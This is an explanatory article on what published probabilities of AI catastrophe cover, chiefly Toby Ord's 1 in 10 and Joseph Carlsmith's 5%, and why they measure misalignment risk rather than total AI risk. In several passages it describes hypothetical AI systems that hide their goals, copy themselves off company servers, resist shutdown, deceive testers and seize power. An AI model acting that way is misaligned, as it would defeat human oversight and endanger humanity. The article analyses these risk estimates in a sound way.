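# Misalignment-only estimates of AI risk and their use as total AI risk

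## What a probability of AI catastrophe can count

Researchers, executives and journalists often sum up the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) in one number, the probability that AI will cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Suppose two people both give 10%, but the first counts only AI systems taking control from humans, while the second counts any catastrophe that AI causes, including one that terrorists or a dictator bring about with AI that works exactly as they want. If the second person attributes half of that 10% to terrorists and dictators, they think a takeover is only half as likely as the first person does. The first person's total for all AI catastrophes will also be above 10%, unless they think the other dangers are negligible.

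A probability of AI catastrophe is informally called P(doom), a term with no fixed definition. The two best-known figures are the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Both concern AI with the wrong goals (Carlsmith explicitly excludes other causes, while Ord's text leaves some doubt), yet people often quote them as the whole risk from AI. Such numbers express a degree of belief and are not based on a record of past catastrophes. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer on the website AISafety.info, compares them to a bet on a match, where someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never played each other.

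### Catastrophe and extinction

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and two outcomes in which people survive: a collapse of civilization from which they never recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". The definition therefore covers a worldwide police state that nobody could ever overthrow, even with eight billion people alive, but not a plague that killed half of humanity if the survivors rebuilt.

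A person's probability of doom can be very different from their probability of existential catastrophe. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a future in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) takes most of the reachable universe and leaves humans the Solar System. On a strict reading, this is an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost almost all of its potential, but many people would not call it doom. One person can therefore consistently hold a 20% chance of doom and a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. One commenter on the post wanted to swap the terms, using "existential risk" for extinction and "doom" for a bad future that people survive.

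### The main causes

The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Five of these paths matter for interpreting the published estimates.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company might train a system to run its research, and the system might learn to hide its goals, copy itself to computers outside the company and resist every attempt to shut it down, until nobody can. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Misalignment is a cause and takeover is an outcome, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. A misaligned system could kill everyone without ever governing anyone, and a fanatic could in principle order an obedient system to take over.

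In misuse, people ask an AI to help cause a catastrophe, and it does. For example, a small cult might have a model design a virus that spreads like measles and kills most of those who catch it, a task that once took a team of trained biologists. Because the AI is already doing what its users ask, better alignment would not help and might even increase the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think other techniques could in principle avoid this. If they are right, progress on alignment could lower someone's estimate of misalignment risk while lowering their estimate of total risk by less, or not at all.

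Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. For example, a president could replace soldiers, police and tax officials with AI systems that obey only the president. Past rulers needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Some people count power concentration as misuse, which it resembles because the AI obeys its users. But the group wants to rule, so the likely result is a permanent, bad political order in which most people are still alive. An estimate that counts only extinction would leave out nearly all of this risk.

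Control could also pass to AI slowly, without a coup or a hostile machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental AI development could end in existential catastrophe as humans lose influence over the systems that run society. For example, firms might replace workers, then managers, then boards with AI because it is cheaper, and governments might follow. Each step would look sensible to whoever took it, but after some decades human decisions would make little difference. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path from job losses to people being unable to afford what they need to survive, and classifies it as unintentional and caused by many agents. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this slow route with accounts of rapid takeover, and counts Ord's and Carlsmith's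 among them.

AI could also make war more likely. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, names a nuclear war caused by AI as one form of doom in its *List of p(doom) values*. For instance, if a country's AI system learned to find a rival's missile submarines in the open ocean, the rival might fire first for fear of losing its deterrent. Nobody would have misused the AI to attack anyone, and the AI would have had no goals of its own. Whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

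*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the harms differently, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural risks". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks.) Slow disempowerment and war would mostly be structural risks. The company's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It considers severe harm from mistakes much less likely than harm from those two, but it sets structural risks aside because each tends to need its own remedy. That choice of focus therefore does not imply that structural risks are improbable.

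Some catastrophes fall under two causes. Suppose a few generals order an AI system to overthrow their government, and it succeeds but then keeps power for itself because it had other goals all along. This could reasonably be classified as power concentration, because of the generals' order, or as misalignment, because the AI kept power. Adding separate estimates for the two causes can therefore count such cases twice. If a forecaster gives 4% to misalignment and 3% to power concentration, and both figures include the same 1% for cases like this, the combined probability is 6%, not 7%.

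A misalignment-only estimate is the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, while total AI risk is the probability of one from AI by any cause. However misalignment is distinguished from other causes, a person's total AI risk cannot be lower than their misalignment-only estimate. This holds only if both figures use the same outcomes, dates and assumptions.

### Five things to fix before comparing two numbers

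People who give a probability of AI catastrophe often don't say which causes it covers. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that some people count only misaligned AI, while others include every existential risk from powerful AI, including misuse. PauseAI says the term most often refers to AI taking over, and notes that the figure from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, refers specifically to takeover. In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton attributes only around half of existential risk from AI to misalignment. On that split, a 5% risk from misalignment would imply a total of about 10%. Hilton's split is rough, and others might divide the risk quite differently.

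The second is the outcome. The causes and outcomes that an estimate counts make up its scope. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios reports both figures in the same article. A future can go really, really badly without killing everyone, so Amodei's higher figure doesn't mean he is more worried than Hubinger. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, identifies at least four different questions behind the published figures: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

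Third, an estimate needs an end date. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and OpenAI board member, put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Compare that with a 10% risk by 2100. Globaia gives a way to put long-range forecasts on a yearly clock. If *P* is the chance of disaster over 75 years and *p* is the chance in any one year, then

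1 − *P* = (1 − *p*)<sup>75</sup>

because humanity has to come through every one of the 75 years. With *P* at 10%, *p* is about 0.14%, or 1 in 710. Christiano's figure for a single year is some seventy times as large. Hubinger's "over 10%" within a decade works out at a little over 1% a year on the same method. The conversion assumes that the risk is equal in every year, which is a poor picture if the danger peaks when superintelligence arrives, but it does show how little two figures of 10% may have in common. Some people set no date at all. Isaac King, in the LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us ever, at any point in the future.

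A condition can change a number just as much. Axios reports that when Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it before alignment is more robust. That is compatible with a much lower overall estimate of disaster, since people might not build superintelligence soon or might solve alignment first, but without its condition the statement would be a forecast of near-certain disaster. Multiplying a conditional estimate by the probability of its condition gives an unconditional one. If someone thinks catastrophe is 30% likely if superintelligence exists by 2050, and that superintelligence is 50% likely to exist by then, their estimate of the risk from superintelligence built by 2050 is 15%. Catastrophes that need no superintelligence, such as the cult's virus, add to that risk. King objects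 to P(doom) partly because people leave out such conditions and then argue about different questions, one about whether superintelligence is coming and the other about whether it would be safe. He recommends dropping the term and naming the events one has in mind.

The fifth is whether the number is the speaker's own impression or one that they have adjusted for other people's views.

### All the evidence or all the causes

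*Independent impression*, a page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deferring to what others believe. You may use other people's arguments, but you do not treat the fact that they hold an opinion as evidence. An all-things-considered belief also takes their opinions into account. If ten well-informed colleagues all think a risk is lower than you think it is, you have some reason to suspect that you are wrong, even if you cannot find the error.

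People keep their own estimate of the risk separate from the one they reach after weighing others' views, because deferring to others can make agreement look more independent than it is. Suppose one respected researcher says 20%, and nine others move their own estimates towards 20% out of respect. An outsider who hears ten similar numbers will think ten people have worked through the question, when perhaps only one has. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk on how to guess at AI risk, advises listeners to form their own guess before mixing it with everyone else's, or at least separately.

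In this strict sense, "all-things-considered" describes the evidence behind an estimate. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that the estimate covers misalignment, misuse, war and every other cause, but an estimate's scope is independent of the evidence behind it. A person who weighs every argument and every expert's opinion and arrives at 8% for a takeover by misaligned AI has made an all-things-considered estimate of misalignment risk alone. The same person's first private hunch about AI catastrophe from any cause would cover all causes without being all-things-considered.

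Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50 percent". He added that he does not usually give that number because other people think the risk is lower, and that he would say 10 to 20% after taking everyone's opinion into account. The two figures cover the same causes and differ only in the weight he gives to other people's judgement. The lower figure could not cover all causes if the higher one covered only misalignment, because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

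Hinton's 10–20% seems to cover AI takeover but not misuse, though he does not say so explicitly. TechSpot, a technology news site, quotes him giving a 10 to 20% chance that "these things will take over" and calling it "just a wild guess". In an interview with Jany Hejuan Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he distinguishes the risk of superintelligent AI taking control from the risk of bad actors misusing AI, which he describes as more urgent. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in The Conversation, reports the same range as the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. That is a different claim, because a takeover need not kill everyone.

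After Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the figure as unscientific, Hinton replied in October 2026 that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Whether that 10% covers brake failure alone or drunk drivers as well hardly matters to a passenger deciding whether to board, but it matters a good deal to someone comparing that bus with another one.

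## What Toby Ord's 1 in 10 covers

Ord's 1 in 10 is one row of a table. Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* lists things that could cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years and gives Ord's own estimate for each. These are the four largest rows and the total:

| Row in Table 6.1 | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
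| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | 17% |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by humans. According to Michael Aird's 2020 post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the "other" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Nuclear war and climate change get 1 in 1,000 each, and the lowest estimate in the table is 1 in a billion.

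The only row about AI in Ord's table is labeled "unaligned artificial intelligence." The table has no separate estimate of the risk from AI as a whole.

The rows are consistent with the total. If the four large risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50) ≈ 17.6%

which Ord rounds to 1 in 6. The total therefore leaves no room for a further AI risk of several per cent outside the listed rows.

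### How exact the number is

According to the table's caption, each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means anything from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. Aird found this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and wondered whether Ord meant that errors of that size would be unremarkable and larger ones still possible. A commenter on the post suggested that the factor of 3 comes from rounding. If Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, any estimate between about 3% and 32% would appear in the table as 1 in 10. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord confirms that he rounded the figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten.

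That rounding would hide a few extra percentage points for misuse. But an error in the estimate could make it too high or too low, while adding a cause it leaves out can only raise the total.

Ord also assumed that people will make substantial efforts to reduce the risks. He writes in *The Precipice* that his estimates would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the situation to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, and he expects it to remove one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, the expected response by this comparison halves the total risk, from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6.

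Ord's comparison covers all the risks together, so it doesn't give a business-as-usual figure for AI. It does mean that his 1 in 10 is the risk he expects to remain after people have worked on alignment and governments have acted. Someone who says 10% on the assumption that nobody acts to reduce the risk is less worried about AI than Ord was.

### A half times a fifth

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Ord explained the number as the product of two others. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%. If they do, he gave humanity an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance that it does not:

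0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50% follows expert opinion. Ord said that AI experts and the public both give about that figure when surveyed, and that anyone with a wildly different number has to justify it. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book in the magazine Nautilus, cites a 2016 survey in which leading AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord's table extends almost sixty years beyond that date, so his 50% was cautious by comparison.

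The 20% is much more a matter of judgement. Ord's main reason for it was that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no reason to start out nearly certain that humans would stay in control, and suggested that the chance they would not was between 5% and 95%. He also said that someone who put the overall risk at 2% would not be so far from his own view, because a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five on a subject this uncertain.

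Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that an obvious danger might be partly self-correcting, because nobody would want to switch on a machine they expected to ruin everything. Ord replied that countries had built nuclear weapons despite the danger, and partly because of it. He also expected developers to disagree about the risk. Some would put it at 50% and others at 2%, and those with the low estimates would be the ones to go ahead.

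Ord is describing AI with aims of its own. "It's actually trying to wrest control of the future," he said. It might spread to millions of unsecured computers, then use payment, threats or enticements to get people to act for it. He mentioned Hitler and Stalin only to show how a single mind can gain great power by manipulating others. He did not claim that the AI would kill everyone. It might keep humans because they were the most interesting thing within its reach, but humanity would still have lost its future. People sometimes quote the 1 in 10 as a probability of extinction, but it also includes outcomes like this one, in which humans survive.

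The interview's discussion of AI does not mention deliberate misuse, and the calculation excludes some forms of it. The 50% is the chance of an AI more intelligent than humanity, but a much less intelligent AI could be enough for a small cult that wants help with a virus.

It is less clear whether Ord's estimate covers a dictator with an obedient superintelligence. He at one point describes the second step as the chance that "we lose our whole potential", which would include a permanent dictatorship. Elsewhere he describes success as humanity staying in charge, but he doesn't say whether rule by one person would count. His reason for the 20%, the difficulty of alignment, doesn't support a risk from dictators, because it would make a dictator's AI less reliable.

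### Other threats

The book's discussion of AI also concentrates on a system that seizes control. Later in the same chapter, in a passage that Aird quotes, Ord says he chose this scenario because he finds it "the most plausible existential risk from AI". He adds that there are "other threats too", and that experts disagree about which poses the greatest existential risk. The two he names are a slow slide in which people hand more and more power to AI systems and inhuman values increasingly shape the future, and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI. He gives no probability for either in that passage.

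Aird could not tell whether Ord had included these other threats in the 1 in 10 or had only mentioned them. To make the question more precise, Aird divided AI catastrophes into five kinds:

- The AI does not even try to follow its operators' instructions or values. It might, for example, plot to take power.
- The AI tries to do what its operators want but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- The AI successfully does what its operators want, against the interests of everyone else.
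- The AI follows the values that people believe they hold, but not what they truly value or would value after more thought.
- An AI with no goals of its own causes danger as a side effect of its normal use, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord's estimate plainly includes AI that defies its operators, and probably also AI that follows the wrong version of human values. The Nautilus extract warns that trying to give an AI human values would produce only a flawed copy of them, which could lead to a world as shallow as the one in *Brave New World*. In the interview, Ord said that if humans did not keep control, the AI systems would have to build a future that was "surpassingly good by our own perspective". An AI that gave people only what they thought they wanted could fail that test without disobeying anyone.

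It is less clear whether the estimate covers catastrophic mistakes. A mistake that ruined humanity's prospects would count as a failure in the second step of Ord's calculation, but his argument is about what an AI would be motivated to do, and he says little about accidents.

The evidence mostly suggests that Ord's estimate excludes misuse, in which operators use AI against everyone else. An AI that does exactly what a terrorist wants is aligned with the terrorist, though one could call it unaligned with humanity. Aird notes one sentence that might suggest a wider meaning, in which Ord warns that some builders will have goals "such as winning wars or maximising profits". In the Nautilus extract, however, Ord adds that such systems, if intelligent enough, would come to deceive and overpower "us". Builders with these goals may neglect ethical constraints, but the danger Ord describes is still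 a machine taking control from humans, which doesn't depend on the AI obeying its builders.

If AI upset the nuclear balance and a war followed, Ord would presumably have counted it under nuclear war. If so, he thought the risk was very small, since his estimate of the total risk from nuclear war is only 1 in 1,000.

Aird's list has no separate entry for the slow slide. Ord calls it a separate threat from the scenario he focused on, but his calculation seems to cover it, because people would have created something more intelligent than themselves and would no longer be in charge. The 20% doesn't depend on how quickly this happens. The AI systems would also be unaligned in the ordinary sense, because they would be steering the future by inhuman values.

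### Three readings of the row

Aird offers three interpretations of Ord's 1 in 10. It might cover all five kinds of catastrophe. It might cover only some of them because the others add a negligible amount. Or it might cover only some of them even though the others are a real danger, which Ord did not estimate directly for some other reason.

The best argument that the 10% covers all AI risk is that Ord's table has a single row for AI and a total that is supposed to include everything. Ord also supports his case with a survey in which half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance that the long-term impact of AGI would be "extremely bad", whatever the cause. But if the 10% included misuse, part of the 20% in the calculation would have to come from people who use obedient AI to do terrible things. Ord explains the 20% without mentioning them, and he labels the row "unaligned".

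Ord is unlikely to have thought that other AI risks were negligible. As Aird points out, Ord's table includes a risk of 1 in a billion, and Ord surely considered AI misuse more dangerous than that. Ord also reports that experts disagree about which AI threat is the greatest, which would be strange if he thought all but one were negligible.

The third interpretation fits the label, the calculation and the passage on other threats, but it is hard to reconcile with the total. Ord included 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers, so he would hardly have left out a danger he had described a few pages earlier.

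Ord may have counted AI misuse under other categories. A virus that terrorists design with an AI's help is an engineered pandemic, and a worldwide dictatorship that survives through AI surveillance is a dystopian scenario, which belongs in the "other" row of his table. The table seems to sort catastrophes partly by what does the damage. Ord's 2024 talk revisiting the risks gives some support for this reading, because he discussed language models that help people make pathogens in the part about pandemics and left them out of the part about AI.

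This version of the third interpretation fits best. The 1 in 10 covers loss of control to AI systems whose aims conflict with human values. Misuse is an additional danger, which the table includes in its total without identifying it as AI risk. Ord does not say any of this explicitly. Aird found no exact definition of "unaligned AI" in the book, and reading the row as Ord's whole estimate for AI does not contradict any explicit statement in it.

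If this is right, the table also limits how much the other causes could add. The difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 6 is about 7 percentage points, and AI would have to be behind every other catastrophe in the table to account for all of it. If AI were behind half of the engineered pandemics and half of the "other" risks, that would add about 2.7 points and bring total AI risk on Ord's 2020 figures to nearly 13%. These halves are only illustrative, and someone who thinks AI will be involved in almost every future bioweapon would choose a higher share.

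Aird's view implies a much larger gap. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four kinds might contribute substantially, and that none seemed more important than the other three combined. If Ord's 1 in 10 covered only AI that defies its operators, the other three would add at least another 10%, bringing the risk from AI alone to about 20%. That is more than Ord gives to all existential risks together. So either Ord thought the other kinds were much less likely than Aird did, or his 1 in 10 already included some of them.

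### What Ord has said since

Ord has repeated the number but has not clarified its scope. In the 2024 talk he again gave "1 in 10 for Unaligned AI". He gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded and "none of them have moved that far". He said that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for AI was mixed, with no clear direction overall.

One reason was that the leading systems had changed. The AI systems he had in mind for the book learned to win games against opponents who tried to stop them, while language models learn to predict text and are not inherently agents. He therefore thought that the takeover scenario he had focused on did not directly apply to language models, though people would probably build agents out of them. Language models had also read vast amounts of human writing, so the difficulty was now making them care about human values rather than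 teaching them what those values were. However, the largest technology companies had begun to race each other, although governments had started to take the danger seriously. These points all concern the likelihood of losing control to AI, and none extends the estimate to other AI risks.

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast Within Reason, Ord says that "AI takeover is only one part of the risk." He adds three others: takeover by a person with AI's help, bioweapons made with AI's help, and gradual disempowerment as AI systems with their own incomes outcompete human workers.

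Ord says he does not know which of the four poses the most risk, and that some attempts to solve one make others worse. He also treats the two kinds of takeover as closely connected, because an AI that could take over by itself could also do it for a person who asked.

In 2020 Ord called an AI seizing control the most plausible of these dangers, so he seems to have become less sure of the ranking. He gives no probabilities on the podcast. If AI takeover were still at 10% and the other three were anywhere near as likely, his total for AI would now be far above 1 in 10. He doesn't say the other three are that likely, and it would be a mistake to use the 2025 list to interpret his 2020 estimate.

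The distinction between misalignment and power concentration appears again in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview about AI systems that improve their successors. Ord describes four separate dangers. One is that a misaligned system might pass its aims on to the systems it helps build. Another is that the first company to go through the process might get so far ahead of its rivals that power becomes much more concentrated. He suggests that the dangers could need different remedies.

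In the same interview, Wiblin (2026) reports, Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. Ord means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. This is close to, though not the same as, the "more intelligent than humanity" of the 2020 interview. In 2020 he gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving within a hundred years. If he now gives it 50% by 2038, the chance by 2120 must be higher. If that chance were 80%, for example, and the 20% in the old calculation stayed the same, the product would be 16%.

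The second factor, the chance of losing control, may have changed as well. Ord told 80,000 Hours that gradual self-improvement, with humans still able to watch and correct the systems, looks "somewhat safer" than the sudden kind people used to imagine. The chance of losing control would have to fall from 20% to 12.5% for the product of the two factors to return to 1 in 10.

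## What Joseph Carlsmith's 5% covers

Carlsmith says much more explicitly than Ord what his number leaves out. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he argues step by step from the arrival of powerful AI to the permanent loss of human control, and gives each step a probability. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Near the start, he warns that he is addressing "a very specific type of worry" and that there are many other reasons to worry about AI, including other possible existential catastrophes.

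The worry concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, with a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would let them do. A program that designed proteins better than any chemist but made no plans of its own would not be an APS system.

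Money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective, so an APS system with the wrong objective might try to get them and to stop people from taking them back. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but doesn't try to outwit the people cleaning it up.

### The six premises

Each premise is about what will happen by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

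| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
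| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for the fifth premise is the chance that AI takes over if its power-seeking has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The chance that all five of the first premises are true is 5.4%.

Carlsmith based the 65% on research at Open Philanthropy, expert opinion and his own view of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. Someone now certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would use 100% instead, which raises the product to 7.9%. He chose the 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks. He kept the other 20% mainly for a future in which collections of specialised programs do the same work without forming anything like an agent.

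The third premise is the first to involve alignment. It compares the difficulty of building an APS system that won't seek power in unintended ways, in any situation it actually encounters, with the difficulty of building one that will but looks good enough for somebody to use. Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very hard. He was much less sure about alignment that is good enough in practice, because developers can also limit a system's capabilities and monitor its behavior. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless the system deceived its testers.

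The trillion dollars in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below that, partly because he expected smaller incidents to alert people first. The fifth premise goes much further. After a trillion-dollar disaster, governments might ban whole classes of AI system, and Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power. His 5%, like Ord's 1 in 10, is therefore the risk he expects to remain after people have tried to prevent the catastrophe.

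Carlsmith's sixth premise leaves a 5% chance that humanity's permanent loss of power would not be an existential catastrophe, because the AI systems in charge might create a good future. He loosely follows Ord's definition of the term, so his overall 5% estimate, like Ord's figure, includes outcomes in which people survive.

### From 5% to more than 10%

Carlsmith did not treat the 5% as precise. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Because the estimate is the product of six probabilities, small changes in each one compound. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the result from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to below 2%.

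Carlsmith also had two doubts about making the estimate at all. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, though only "hazily". To that extent, the 5% is an all-things-considered estimate in the strict sense, but it still covers only the risk from misalignment.

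In May 2022 he added notes to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new probabilities for the six premises, so the table above no longer matches his estimate. One note calls the new figure his "current overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070". "Overall" refers to the whole argument rather than a single premise, though out of context it could be taken to mean total AI risk. The estimate at least doubled, but it still covers the same cause and the same period. A summary on the EA Forum, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, leaves out the cause and presents both figures as the chance that advanced AI brings about an existential catastrophe.

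### Cases that break a premise

One reason the product of the six premises is lower than total AI risk is that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith suggests that somebody might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to use, that researchers might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive, or that a system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power.

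Because of such cases, Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound even on the risk from power-seeking AI. He would raise it by "a percentage point or two" to cover these cases, which gives 6 or 7%. He calls this adjustment especially unprincipled.

Some readers thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. When he posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the EA Forum in April 2021, Rob Bensinger objected that an estimate of 6% amounts to 94% confidence that no such disaster will happen. Bensinger suspected the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people are reluctant to give any single step a probability near 100%, so adding steps to an argument lowers the final number whether or not the conclusion is likely.

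Carlsmith checked his estimate by restating the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

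In his reply to Bensinger, Carlsmith said that the six premises captured most of his own probability. He did not think that the cases outside them made up more than, say, half of the risk. If they did make up half, his 2021 figure for power-seeking AI would have been about 10% instead of 5%.

This dispute was about power-seeking AI. Carlsmith asked Bensinger which scenarios outside the premises justified a higher number, and excluded any without misaligned, power-seeking AI. But in the same reply he listed public estimates for comparison, including Ord's 10% and the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers that Ord had used. The survey covered every cause and set no date, so a researcher who answered 5% could have thought takeover much less likely than Carlsmith did.

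### Causes outside the argument

Carlsmith's number is also below total AI risk because it leaves out some causes entirely. In footnote 182, attached to the sentence that adds the percentage point or two, he says the addition does not include scenarios that don't center on misaligned power-seeking. He gives two examples: AI systems that "empower human actors in the wrong ways", and misaligned AI that causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power.

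The extra points therefore do not cover these causes. They widen the estimate from catastrophes in which all six premises hold to any catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI, which still excludes a dictator with obedient AI. Someone might accept Carlsmith's adjusted 6 or 7% and also give 3% to catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI and 1% to misalignment without power-seeking, neither of which Carlsmith estimated. If the categories do not overlap, that person's estimate of total AI risk by 2070 would be 10 or 11%.

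Even without the footnote, the premises would exclude most misuse. They concern systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, because of problems with their objectives. An AI system that takes over a country's ministries on a general's orders is doing what its user intended, so they exclude it. They would cover a misaligned system that helped the general in order to gain influence for itself, even though the two resulting dictatorships could look alike from outside. Carlsmith mentions backing dictators and terrorists as one way such a system might gain power.

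Carlsmith's estimate is narrower than a full misalignment-only estimate because it leaves out catastrophic misalignment without power-seeking. He gives no example of this, but one might be a system that governments use to cool the planet by altering the upper atmosphere. If it pursued the wrong target, it could permanently ruin the climate without ever resisting an order or acquiring anything. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes misaligned power-seeking as one class of risk from losing control of AI and treats misuse as a separate pathway.

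It is harder to say whether the 5% covers a slow loss of control. A gradual takeover counts if the AI systems are seeking power, because Carlsmith does not require a sudden coup. Many systems could each take a little power, and a system could gain it peacefully by selling useful goods and services. A gradual loss of control seems not to count if firms and governments hand over one decision after another to systems that aren't seeking power, as could happen in the slow scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Carlsmith also excludes a future in which humanity knowingly chooses to share power with AI, which he thinks may ultimately be the right path.

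In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales similarly distinguishes AI systems that actively seize power from two other dangers, power concentration and a world that AI has made too complex for people to steer. Bales cites Carlsmith's report only when discussing AI systems that seize power.

### What readers asked in 2021

Haydn Belfield, another commenter on the draft, asked whether it matters much that an AI system is the one taking over. The report lists eleven factors that could help a misaligned system gain power, including hacking, secrecy, money and control of automated factories. Belfield thought all but the capacity for mass destruction would also help a small group of people with advanced AI. He suggested replacing "PS-misaligned AI system" (PS stands for power-seeking) with "power-hungry small group" throughout, and asked whether the text would read any differently.

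Carlsmith replied that he was "definitely concerned about misuse scenarios too", and that the line between misuse and misalignment can blur, but that he had wanted to focus on misalignment in his report. He said one practical difference is that misalignment makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant. He mostly left how to weigh the two risks for another time.

This reply shows that Carlsmith did not think misuse was negligible, even though he left it out. His estimate of total AI risk must therefore have been higher than his figure for power-seeking AI, but he did not indicate how much higher.

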